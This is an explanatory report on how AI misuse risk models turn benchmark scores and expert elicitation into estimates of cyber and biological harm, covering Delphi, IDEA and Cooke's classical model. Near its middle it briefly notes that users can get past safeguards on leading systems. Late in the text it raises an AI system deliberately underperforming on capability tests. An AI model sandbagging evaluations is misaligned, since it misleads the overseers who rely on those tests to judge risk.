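# Expert probability estimates in AI misuse risk models, and the cruxes behind expert disagreement

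## What is an AI misuse risk model, and why does it rely on expert judgement?

An AI misuse risk model is a step-by-step estimate of how much harm people could do with the help of an AI system. Modelers pick one threat, such as a cyberattack on a large company or the deliberate release of a pathogen, list what would have to happen for it to cause harm, and assign a number to each part. Measurements exist for only a few of these numbers, so modelers get the rest by questioning experts under a fixed procedure.

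Such models are needed because AI companies test what a system can do, and the results do not show how much more likely an attack has become. Before a release, a developer gives its new system a series of hacking or biology tasks and reports how many it completed. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that the biology section of OpenAI's safety document for o1 contains many measurements of the system's capabilities but does not translate them into real-world risk. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) notes that it is hard to tell whether weak performance means a system is safe or whether strong performance means it is too risky. Yet some of the rules developers must apply refer to harm itself. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses a threshold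 of $1 billion in economic damage, which capability tests do not measure.

### The basic terms, with a small example

Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), define a risk model as "a structured account of how a capability could lead to harm", together with the likely size or probability of that harm.

In a simple misuse risk model, ten criminal groups each attempt a certain attack once a year. To succeed, a group has to get into the victim's network and then do damage there. Without AI, 20% of attempts get in, and 25% of those go on to do damage. The number of groups and the two percentages are the model's parameters, the separate quantities that somebody has to estimate. The 25% is a conditional probability because it applies only to groups that are already inside. Multiplying the percentages gives each attempt a 5% chance of success, so the ten groups together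 average half a successful attack a year. This is the baseline risk, the risk without the AI capability in question.

Now the groups obtain an AI system that raises their chance of getting in to 30% and their chance of then doing damage to 40%. These increases are uplift, which means any gain in an attacker's chance of success, speed or reach from using AI. Each attempt now succeeds 12% of the time, and the yearly average rises to 1.2 attacks. Subtracting the baseline leaves a marginal risk of 0.7 attacks a year. The average more than doubled, although neither percentage did, because gains at successive steps multiply. If ten more groups also try because the attack is easier, the average becomes 2.4 a year and the marginal risk 1.9, even though the AI system's test scores haven't changed.

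People often make mistakes with conditional probabilities. An expert who took the question about damage to mean the whole attack would answer 5% instead of 25%. The model would then double-count the difficulty of getting in, making the baseline chance per attempt 1% instead of 5%. Murray and Papadatos's team therefore told participants to assume that the attacker had already completed the earlier steps and had full access to the AI system. The team still had to discard the answers of two experts who had misread the question.

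Their pilot study covered one step, developing and deploying malicious software, in a six-part model of an attack by a cybercrime group on a large American company. Professional forecasters, in a separate exercise, estimated a 25% baseline chance of success at this step. The experts put the chance at 30% to 35% with the AI systems of early 2025, and at 40% to 65% with a system able to solve the hardest tasks in Cybench, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks for scoring AI systems) drawn from hacking competitions.

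### Why past attacks do not supply the numbers

Insurers estimate the probability of a house fire from records of past fires, and risk modellers use historical data in the same way where they can. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) draws on threat intelligence data, historical case studies and expert review for the baseline of its cyber models. Ordinary cybercrime is frequent enough to leave a usable record, but the attacks that worry policymakers most are too rare to do so.

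Bioterrorism is the clearest case. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the probability that an individual or a very small group causes an epidemic at 0.15% a year at baseline, and at 1% a year if future AI systems cross certain capability thresholds and nobody adds safeguards. The historical record is poor evidence for distinguishing between these rates, because the chance of fifty years passing without such an epidemic is about 93% at the lower rate and still about 60% at the higher one, which is almost seven times as large. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, note that the absence of recent biological attacks sets an upper bound on the risk. That bound rules out high rates but doesn't show which of the low rates is right. Because such events are rare, it is also difficult to find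 out who forecasts them well, since even a poor forecaster will usually be right that nothing happens this year.

The rarity of past attacks matters more because the conditions behind the record keep changing, as attackers respond to what is easy, possible and profitable. Computer worms, malicious programs that spread between machines on their own, have a longer history than most threats, and Halstead and Righetti trace how their use changed. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly launched worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Security then improved, individuals largely lost the ability, and states carried out the recent major attacks. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked powerful attack tools from the US National Security Agency, and within two months attackers had used them in the worms WannaCry and NotPetya. An analyst who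 used the yearly rate from 2000 would overstate what a lone hacker can do today, and one who used the rate from 2015 would overlook how many people might try again if the tools became available to them, which an AI system might bring about.

There is also no record of the effect of a capability that has only just appeared. Incident reports involving AI are still too scarce for robust statistics, according to the methodology paper by Murray and colleagues, and the existing ones may be a poor guide to how newer systems behave. Experiments called uplift studies can provide some of the missing evidence by comparing people who have AI help with a task to people who have none. Their results bear much more directly on a model's parameters than benchmark scores do, but the studies are expensive, each one concerns a particular AI system, and the systems change quickly. SaferAI, the organisation behind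 both the pilot and the methodology paper, hopes that better measurements will in time make its models less dependent on expert opinion. For now, modellers have a rough historical baseline and some test scores, and must use judgement to connect the two.

### Who answers, and what they give

Subject experts and superforecasters usually make these judgements. Subject experts know the threat. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, for example, 59% of the experts reported a background in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% held a doctorate. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. They know less about viruses or software, but they have practice turning mixed evidence into a probability, a skill many subject experts have had no reason to learn.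 In some studies, both groups answer the same questions so that researchers can compare their answers. In SaferAI's methodology, superforecasters also question the experts about their reasoning during the discussion.

The panels are small. Righetti had six experts and five superforecasters review his estimates, and the worm survey had 17 to 21 respondents per wave. Murray and colleagues invited twenty specialists in AI and cybersecurity to take part in the pilot, and seven answered every question. Few people have the right combination of knowledge, and those who do are busy. A full risk model can take up to a month of their part-time work.

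Each expert gives a probability or a quantity, often with a range, and a reason for it. SaferAI's procedure asks for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between those two values. The reason matters because no outcome will soon show whether the number was right. One expert in the pilot, told that the AI system could solve only the easiest of the five tasks, raised the 25% baseline by only two points. The expert explained that an attacker with a 25% chance of success probably already had the skills in question. Other specialists can examine and dispute that explanation, which they couldn't do if they had only the 27% estimate.

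Studies commonly report the median, the middle answer when all are ranked from lowest to highest, because one extreme answer can shift the average. In the pilot, six of the seven experts first gave answers between 25% and 35% for the same easy task, and the seventh gave 75%. The average was 35%, equal to the highest of the other six answers, while the median was 28%. After a few minutes of discussion, the seventh expert lowered their answer to 30%.

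A 90% interval shows how uncertain an estimate is. The person giving it believes there is a 90% chance that the true value lies inside it, a 5% chance that it lies below and a 5% chance that it lies above. Righetti's 90% interval for the baseline figure of 0.15% a year runs from 0.02% to 1.4%. The top is seventy times the bottom, so the 0.15% figure alone leaves out most of the information.

When Righetti's reviewers made their own estimates, each gave a low, a middle and a high value. The published interval runs from the median of the low values to the median of the high ones, so it shows how unsure a typical reviewer was. It doesn't measure how much the reviewers disagreed, though it is easy to misread that way. A panel that sharply disagreed could produce the same interval as a panel in full agreement.

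### The precedent of nuclear safety

Nuclear regulators faced a similar shortage of data decades ago, because severe reactor accidents are too rare to show how often they happen. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2024 *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* lists what the commission, its licensees and other agencies have asked experts to estimate. For NUREG-1150, a study of severe accidents at five American plants, experts judged how often components would fail, how an accident would progress and how radioactive material would behave. Other panels estimated how often cooling pipes would break, how strongly earthquakes might shake a site, how likely volcanic activity was at a planned waste repository, and how often operators would make mistakes. *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis* (Hora and Iman, 1989) explains that the analyses need probabilities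 where other sources of information are unavailable or cost too much. According to *Use of expert judgment in NUREG--1150*, analysts developed the formal procedure in response to criticism of the commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which had lacked a comprehensive analysis of its own uncertainty. The commission's guidance states that elicitation is no substitute for collecting data and does not necessarily create knowledge, but is a workable alternative where further data collection is impractical.

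The precedent supports asking experts in a disciplined way, but it gives less reason to trust their answers when the hazard is a person. Unlike a pipe or an earthquake, a person can study the defences and look for the weakest point. Specialists have argued at length over whether quantitative risk assessment suits terrorism at all. Righetti thinks it is useful when the model is simple and qualitative discussion accompanies the numbers, but acknowledges that experts using similar models have reached vastly different conclusions, for instance on the risk of nuclear terrorism.

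### Headline numbers and cruxes

Most readers of a risk model see only its headline number, the overall estimate that a model or survey reports. In the survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, for example, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI systems had acquired certain capabilities. Readers can use these numbers to compare risks, but they can't tell from them what arguments led to the estimates.

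Those arguments often come down to a crux, a question whose answer, if known, would substantially change a person's estimate or decision. When Murray and colleagues asked about an AI system able to solve the second-hardest of their five tasks, three experts' final estimates put the attacker's chance of success at 55% to 60%, and the other two put it at 33%. The average, 48%, matches none of the five estimates and doesn't show that the experts disagreed about whether skill at competition puzzles carries over to real attacks.

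Agreement on the overall risk can also mislead, because it can hide disagreement about the parameters. Halstead and Righetti report that the experts and superforecasters in the worm survey broadly agreed on the size of the risk but differed widely on parameters such as the willingness of states to launch an attack and the abilities of mid-level criminal groups. Such differences can cancel out when the parameters are multiplied. For example, forty attackers with a 5% chance of success each and ten attackers with a 20% chance each both produce an average of two successful attacks. But someone who expects the forty weaker attackers has more reason to favour restricting public access to an AI system, since respondents in the same survey pointed out that such restrictions mainly hinder the less skilled.

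## How is a threat broken into steps that can each be given a number?

A misuse risk model usually comes down to one multiplication:

expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per successful attack

If an attack has several steps, the probability of success is itself a product:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × … × P(step n | steps 1 to n−1)

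The vertical bar means "given", so these are conditional probabilities, like the 25% in the example of the ten criminal groups. That example had one attempt per group and no damage figure. The invented example below includes both a number of attempts and a damage figure, for an attack with three steps.

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 20 | 24 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |
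| Probability of success | 50% × 40% × 50% = 10% | 60% × 50% × 50% = 15% | 1.5 |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2.2 million | 1.1 |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $47.5 million | 2.4 |

The marginal risk is $27.5 million a year. AI raises the risk by bringing in new attackers, letting each one try more often, making attempts more likely to succeed and making successes more harmful. An analyst who looked only at the steps of the attack would find that AI made success 1.5 times as likely, but would miss most of the increase in damage.

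SaferAI turned this multiplication into a six-step procedure in two December 2025 papers. The steps are choosing scenarios, decomposing them, setting the baseline, choosing indicators of what an AI system can do, mapping those indicators to the parameters, and aggregating the results. The methodology paper, by Murray and colleagues, describes the procedure, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. The methodology paper also proposes it for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI systems, but not for diffuse effects such as job losses. SaferAI has since started work on the CBRN threats.

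### Choosing scenarios and dividing them into steps

Nobody can estimate the success rate of "a cyberattack" in general, so each scenario specifies an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The categories in the methodology paper allow 560 combinations. Murray and colleagues discard the implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence targets, and prefer attacks that have been common and that AI seems likely to help. They classify attackers on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation, which runs from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states).

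This way of choosing scenarios favours familiar attacks. A new type of attack has no attackers at baseline, and multiplying zero by any uplift still gives zero, so modellers would have to guess the absolute number of attackers. The nine scenarios also don't add up to the total risk from cybercrime, because each one had to be narrow enough for experts to judge.

The cyber study divides the attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The catalogue lists 14 tactics, which are objectives such as Initial Access (getting into the network) or Lateral Movement (spreading to other machines in it). A tactic becomes a step in the model only if failing at it would end the attack. Murray and colleagues also leave out tactics whose difficulty is already counted in another step.

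At some steps, the attacker has a choice of methods. If two independent methods work 30% and 20% of the time and the attacker can try both, the chance that at least one works is 30% + 20% − 6% = 44%. If trying one rules out the other, the chance is between 20% and 30%, depending on how often attackers choose each. If the attacker needs both to work, the chance is 6%.

Modellers also have to decide how finely to divide an attack. Narrow steps are easier to think about and to match to tests of AI capability, but more steps don't guarantee a more accurate total. Splitting a step means naming particular routes, and the modeller will leave out some that an expert judging the whole step might have allowed for. Experts may also picture a different route for each smaller step, so that the combined numbers don't correspond to any attack that could happen.

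The models also simplify by treating each step as either a success or a failure. A real intruder might get in but leave traces that make a later step harder.

### Setting the baseline

The cyber study gives one baseline in full, for a scenario in which criminal groups of about ten people attack companies with 75 to 250 employees using ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's data so that the attackers can demand payment. It assumes 10 such groups, each making 200 attempts a year. Five of the steps have baseline probabilities between 50% and 80%, which multiply to about 11%. Four easier steps, at 80% to 90% each, lower the chance that an attempt succeeds to 6.4%. That gives 128 successful attacks a year and, at about $800,000 each, expected damage of $102 million.

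Murray and colleagues took these values from security companies, government agencies, law enforcement, the trade press and individual cases. Choosing a value can take a lot of judgement, as it did for the ransom figure. The security company Sophos reported a median payment of $106,000 in 2025 for companies with this revenue. The team scaled that up to a mean of $550,000, assuming the same ratio of mean to median as in an earlier Sophos survey. It then assumed that 30% of victims pay, based on data from two firms that track such payments, for an average of $165,000 per successful attack. In Sophos's own survey, 56% of victims across all company sizes paid and recovered their data. Using 56% would raise the damage per attack by about 18%, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the other parameters.

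As a check, the team scaled up the groups' ransom income to cover the roughly 3,000 people it thinks work in this trade. This gave $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million that the payment-tracking firm Chainalysis reported worldwide for 2024. But the check covers only ransoms, and four fifths of the damage in the model is the victims' recovery costs.

A specialist reviewed each baseline. To test whether these reviews catch errors, SaferAI falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them. According to the methodology paper, he objected to all three. This is some evidence that reviewers catch large errors, but a test with one reviewer and three values can't show how large an error must be for a reviewer to notice it.

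### Bringing in AI

To estimate the effect of AI, modellers need an indicator, which is something measurable about an AI system that experts can use as evidence. SaferAI chose benchmarks because they are cheap and work for any system. It kept two of more than twenty, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench consists of real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

Each parameter is linked to one of the two benchmarks. Some of the links are weak. For example, the chance that a victim pays is linked to Cybench because that benchmark includes cryptography tasks, which might reflect how well attackers can encrypt data. The experts in SaferAI's pilot had already disagreed about how much could be inferred about real attacks from such scores.

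The experts see a series of tasks in order of difficulty. For each task, they estimate the parameter assuming that task is the hardest one the AI system can reliably solve. Five tasks give five points on a curve. When a new system appears, the modeller finds its place on the curve instead of questioning the experts again.

However, real systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. Murray and colleagues ranked the 47 BountyBench tasks from easiest to hardest, and OpenAI's o3 had solved the 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. Those ranks add up to 113, and the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated o3 as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and none of the others. They acknowledge that this method is imperfect.

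The study gives results for two levels of capability. The first represents the best published scores as of October 2025, which were 55% on Cybench for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.5% on BountyBench for o3. Newer systems had no published BountyBench results at the time, so this level probably understated what AI could already do. The second, called saturation, represents a hypothetical system that solves every task.

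Both levels assume that safeguards don't stop attackers from using the system. The formula could include another factor for the chance that attackers get past the safeguards, but the team left it out because determined users can still get around the safeguards on leading systems.

### What the experts answered

Human specialists estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine scenarios, the ransomware attack on smaller companies. Murray and colleagues invited 43 experts to a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates in rounds and revise them after seeing those of others. The nine who took part each had to give 50 best guesses, covering five tasks for each of ten parameters, with a range and a reason for every guess. They then had to reconsider their guesses after an online discussion.

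The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups or the cost of an attack, than about probabilities, and the gap on quantities widened as the tasks got harder. This may partly be because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a number of attackers has no upper limit. But the experts also disagreed on substance. Some expected AI to bring in new criminal groups. Others replied that newcomers are kept out by the need to be accepted by an established ransomware operation, not by a lack of technical skill. Whether victims would pay more often was among the most disputed questions, since an AI system that is good at code may be no better at negotiating.

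A few answers suggest that the task was too demanding. One expert, apparently overlooking the baseline, gave a value a third of it, and another gave the same estimate for every task on a benchmark. The team also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as people might if they knew their colleagues disagreed with them. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts hardly adjusted their ranges.

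For the other eight scenarios, the team replaced the human panel with Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five invented specialists, including a malware analyst and a network defender. On the ransomware scenario, where a comparison was possible, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and differed by at most 15%. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Such gaps grow when the parameters are multiplied. For example, halving the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage cuts the total to an eighth. In Murray and colleagues' comparison, the human experts' estimates implied far larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts' did, in some places more than ten times larger.

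The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, perhaps because the five personas were too alike. They sometimes gave a lower estimate for a harder task, which makes no sense because a system that can solve the harder task is assumed to be able to solve the easier ones too. One specialist checked all their estimates for implausible values. None of this shows that the human panel was right, but if it was, the results for the other eight scenarios are probably too low.

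### Carrying the uncertainty through

Every estimate comes with a range, and multiplying the ends of the ranges gives an unrealistically wide result. For the ransomware scenario with the AI of October 2025, the simulated experts' 90% intervals run from about 4 to 58 groups, from 71 to 588 attempts each, from 0.4% to 15% for the chance of success, and from $280,000 to $1.8 million for recovery costs. The product of all the high values is almost 30,000 times the product of all the low ones. Either product would be right only if every parameter were at the same end of its range.

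Monte Carlo simulation avoids this by repeatedly drawing a random value for each parameter from its distribution. SaferAI first fits a curve to each expert's best guess and range. The computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every parameter from that expert's curves, multiplies the values and records the result. It does this 100,000 times, and the results form a distribution. For the scenario above, the 90% interval runs from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year, a factor of about 200. That is still very wide, but far narrower than the factor of 30,000, because extreme draws seldom coincide.

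A Bayesian network organises these calculations in a diagram where each quantity is a point and arrows show which quantities depend on which. The benchmark scores are at the top, the attack steps and other parameters are below them, and the total damage is at the bottom. When the modeller enters a higher score, the distributions of all the parameters that depend on it change, and so does the total damage.

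The table below shows how the parameters change in the ransomware scenario. The baseline column gives best estimates, and the other two give the peaks of the simulated experts' distributions.

| Parameter | Baseline | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Execution | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Privilege Escalation | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Lateral Movement | 65% | 70% | 71% |
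| Impact | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Victim pays | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Recovery cost per attack | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

No single step changes dramatically, but multiplying the values in each column as in the baseline gives about $260 million a year with October 2025 AI and about $590 million at saturation, compared with $102 million without AI.

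The simulated totals are quite different, with distributions that peak at $103 million and $196 million. The $103 million comes from a different calculation than the baseline of $102 million, so their closeness doesn't mean that the AI of October 2025 added nothing. When the ranges are wide and lopsided, the most likely value of their product can be far below the product of their most likely values. Initial Access, for example, peaks at 66%, but its interval runs from 18% to 93%, and one low draw greatly reduces the chance that the whole chain succeeds. The peaks for the nine steps multiply to about 11%, or 3.7% with the payment step included, while the simulated chance of success peaks at 1.6%. A fair comparison uses the same calculation for both sides, so the study reports the ratio of the average risk with AI to the average risk without it.

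The simulated distribution also leaves out random variation in damage from year to year, because it shows only how unsure the experts are about the annual average. A few enormous attacks can account for much of the damage over a long period, and experts find it hard to allow for such extremes when they give a range. Murray and colleagues therefore expect their method to underestimate risks of this sort, and recommend modelling the extremes separately.

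### Results across the nine scenarios

With the AI of October 2025, estimated total risk rises above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. All results in the next table come from the simulated experts.

| Attacker level | Scenario | Total risk | Chance of success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and invoice fraud | Higher | Higher |
| OC2 | Data theft and extortion | Higher | Not higher |
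| OC2 | Stealing and selling access | Higher | Higher |
| OC3 | Flooding a service with traffic | Higher | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware, smaller company | Higher | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware, large company | Lower | Higher |
| OC4 | Sabotage of smaller infrastructure | Higher | Higher |
| OC4 | Sabotage of large infrastructure | Higher | Higher |
| OC5 | Espionage by a leading state | Lower | Not higher |

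Phishing by amateurs shows the largest increase. The simulated experts attributed this to AI already being good at writing personalized emails and gathering information about their recipients. Among more skilled attackers, skill doesn't predict the size of the increase. The estimated totals are substantially higher still at saturation.

The two decreases came partly from the simulated experts' argument that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, and partly from how the experts gave their ranges. For quantities such as the number of attackers, SaferAI uses a curve whose average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. Suppose a quantity's baseline has a lowest value of 10, a most likely value of 20 and a highest value of 150, so its average is 40. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to 22 but gives a range of only 10 to 40, the average drops to 23. The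 model then shows risk falling by almost half, even though the expert thinks AI helps attackers a little. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often narrowed skewed ranges like this, so the two decreases are weak evidence that AI hinders attackers.

To see where the changes come from, the team divided the credit among the parameters using Shapley values, which average each parameter's contribution over every order in which the parameters could change. When parameters multiply, each one's share depends only on the logarithm of the ratio of its new value to its old one. In the invented example at the start of this section, the higher chance of success gets 47% of the credit, the extra attackers and the extra attempts get 21% each, and the greater damage gets 11%.

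No parameter is the largest contributor in all nine models. The number of attempts is never the largest, because the simulated experts thought that attackers would still worry about detection and lack the infrastructure for many more attacks. Among the attack steps, Execution, Impact and Initial Access gain the most overall, followed by Lateral Movement and Privilege Escalation, though the order varies by scenario.

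Two pairs of scenarios differ mainly in the size of the target, to test whether AI lets attackers move on to larger and better-defended victims. The ransomware pair showed no clear sign of this. In the infrastructure pair, the number of attackers targeting large facilities grew faster than the number targeting small ones, but successful attacks on large facilities did not grow faster than those on small ones. The team calls all of these results illustrative and advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

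### Parameters that move together

The simulation draws the parameters independently within each expert's answers, which causes errors if the parameters actually rise and fall together. Suppose the number of attackers is equally likely to be 10 or 30, and their chance of success is equally likely to be 5% or 15%. Independent draws produce four equally likely results: 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 4.5 expected successful attacks. The average is 2, and the worst case has a 25% chance.

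Now suppose that an attack which works well attracts more attackers, so that the high values always occur together. Only 0.5 and 4.5 remain possible. The average rises to 2.5, and the chance of the worst case doubles to 50%. If a larger number of attackers instead drives companies to improve their defences, 30 attackers go with a 5% chance and 10 attackers with a 15% chance, and the result is 1.5 either way. In general,

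average of (X × Y) = average of X × average of Y + covariance of X and Y

where the covariance is positive if X and Y tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Independent draws set it to zero.

Asking experts how likely each step is if the earlier ones succeeded doesn't solve this problem. The condition accounts for the order of events within an attack, but an expert can still be wrong about several steps for the same reason, such as underrating how useful AI is to criminals in general.

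SaferAI's method allows for some of these links. Each draw takes all its values from one expert, so one who expects many attackers and a high chance of success contributes high values for both at once. All the parameters also depend on the benchmark scores, so they tend to rise together as AI improves. Modellers could go further by adding a shared cause to the network, such as the attacker's skill, or by using a copula, a mathematical function that links distributions without changing any of them individually. Murray and colleagues chose not to use copulas, to keep the models simple, and acknowledge that the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers is missing. The models also leave out the response of defenders, whose protections stay the same however capable AI becomes.

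An error in the benchmark scores affects every parameter that depends on them. If testers fail to bring out everything an AI system can do, or if the system deliberately underperforms, all of those parameters will be too low. The methodology paper predicts that this possibility, if included, would outweigh any other parameter in the models.

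## How are probabilities obtained from experts and combined?

The way analysts question experts and combine their answers can change a risk estimate even if no expert changes their mind. Suppose three experts put the chance that an attack succeeds at 1%, 5% and 30%. The mean is 12%, but the median is 5%. The experts may also have understood the question differently, or stuck too closely to the first number they saw. Analysts often use one of three procedures to deal with these problems. The Delphi method collects anonymous answers in several rounds. The IDEA protocol adds a discussion and a standard format for asking for ranges. Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers.

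### The Delphi method

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s as an alternative to the committee meeting, where a senior or forceful member can sway the others. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes the method's purpose as obtaining the most reliable consensus of a group of experts.

In the Delphi method, a facilitator sends each expert the background material and the questions. The experts answer alone and write down their reasons. The facilitator then removes the names, summarises the answers and the main arguments, and sends the summary to everyone. The experts revise their answers, and the process repeats until the answers stop changing or the planned rounds are over. The result is a statistic such as the median, so the experts don't have to agree on a joint answer. *Experiments in Group Prediction*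 (Dalkey, 1968) lists the method's defining features as anonymity, controlled feedback and a statistical group response.

*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which the facilitator invites anyone whose answer falls outside the middle half to defend or reconsider it. If the middle half ran from 10% to 20%, an expert who had answered 60% would be asked to explain or reconsider that answer. This can bring out information that only one expert has. But the facilitator asks only the outliers to defend their answers, and an expert without a firm view may find it easier to move towards the group.

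Dalkey reported that answers converged over the rounds in most of the RAND experiments. Answers also converge when people follow the majority, so convergence isn't evidence of accuracy. In *Delphi Assessment*, also published by RAND, Sackman (1974) concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and that more rigorous questionnaire techniques should replace it except in informal exercises.

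Delphi studies are also slow. According to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), a three-round study usually takes three to four months. Researchers still use the method widely, partly because it leaves a written record of who changed an estimate and why. SaferAI, for example, used it for its ransomware scenario.

### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts first investigate the question, and each gives a private estimate. The facilitator shows them everyone's estimates anonymously, and they discuss the evidence and what the question means. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the analyst combines the second estimates mathematically.

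The discussion is not meant to produce agreement. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, for example, participants scored possible developments anonymously before and after discussing them. They used the discussion to share information and settle the meaning of terms, and the organisers kept the scores private to limit peer pressure.

The protocol also asks experts for the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess, and finally their confidence that the truth lies in the range. SaferAI asks for the same four numbers. According to *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, asking for a range and a best guess in this way is one of the protocol's techniques for reducing overconfidence. Starting with the extremes makes experts think about how the answer could be very low or very high before they give a best guess, which they might otherwise build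 a narrow range around.

Because experts choose their own confidence levels, the analyst has to put the ranges on a common scale. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, used this formula for the lower end, and the corresponding one for the upper end:

new lower end = best guess − (best guess − old lower end) × (target confidence ÷ stated confidence)

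For example, an expert gives a best guess of 20% and is 60% confident that the true value is between 10% and 40%. To convert this to an 80% range, the analyst multiplies both distances from the best guess by 80/60, which gives 6.7% to 46.7%. The expert sees the new range and can change it in the second round.

Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol on 76 people, who answered 14 questions about future conditions on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the size of the coral trout catch. The true answers to 13 of the questions later became available. Of the 58 people who completed both rounds, 44 changed at least one best guess, and 36 of those 44 became more accurate overall. The typical group's 80% ranges contained the true answer 69% of the time in the first round and 77% in the second.

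The study had no comparison group that revised its answers without feedback or discussion, so some of the improvement may have come simply from taking a second look. The effect on the groups' best guesses was also small. When a group's combined best guess changed, it moved closer to the truth only about half the time.

Combining answers helped more. In the second round, six of the eight groups were more accurate than three quarters of the individuals. Pooling all 58 people did no better than the average group of five to nine, which is somewhat reassuring for risk studies with panels of that size. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, so the organisers couldn't have used them to pick the best forecasters in advance. However, the reef has years of monitoring data, so this result may not carry over to questions where specialist knowledge has to make up for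 missing data.

### Cooke's classical model

In Roger Cooke's model, experts answer seed questions before or alongside the real ones. The analyst knows the answers to the seed questions, or will soon know them, and uses them to test the experts. For each seed question, an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile, which are the values that the expert thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

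The analyst then counts how often the truth fell into each of the four intervals that these values create. For a well-calibrated expert, about 5% of the true answers lie below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the 50th, 45% between the 50th and the 95th, and 5% above. With 20 seed questions, the expected counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. The calibration score is the probability that an expert with perfect calibration would do at least this badly by chance:

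I = Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

calibration = P(χ² with 3 degrees of freedom > 2 × q × I)

Here sᵢ is the observed share of true answers in interval i, pᵢ is the expected share and q is the number of seed questions. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores about 0.62, while one with counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5, whose 90% ranges missed half the answers, scores about 0.0001.

Weighting experts by calibration alone would reward them for giving enormous ranges, so the model also uses an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration falls below a cutoff. Because calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands, as in this example, they usually affect the weights much more than the information scores do.

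*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a test by Cooke and Goossens in which Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. But Cooke and Goossens measured success with the same formula and seed questions used to set the weights. An expert who got lucky on those questions would gain a high weight, and the same lucky answers would then raise the group's score.

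A fairer test uses some questions to set the experts' weights and others to score the group's combined estimates. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, report that such tests also favour weighting by performance. They caution that all of this evidence concerns measurable quantities, such as prices, and that judging experts on the probabilities they give to events takes far more seed questions. A single yes-or-no outcome shows very little about whether 10% or 20% was the better estimate.

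Even when experts are estimating quantities, a short test may not identify the best ones. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's objection that ten seed questions are too few to show whether an expert is calibrated. They calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

The cutoff can make this problem worse. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) reports a simulation with eight artificial experts, 20 seed questions and 40 new questions. Without a cutoff, Cooke's weights reduced the error on the new questions by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. When the analyst chose the cutoff that worked best on the seed questions, almost all the weight went to one or two experts, and most or all of the gain disappeared.

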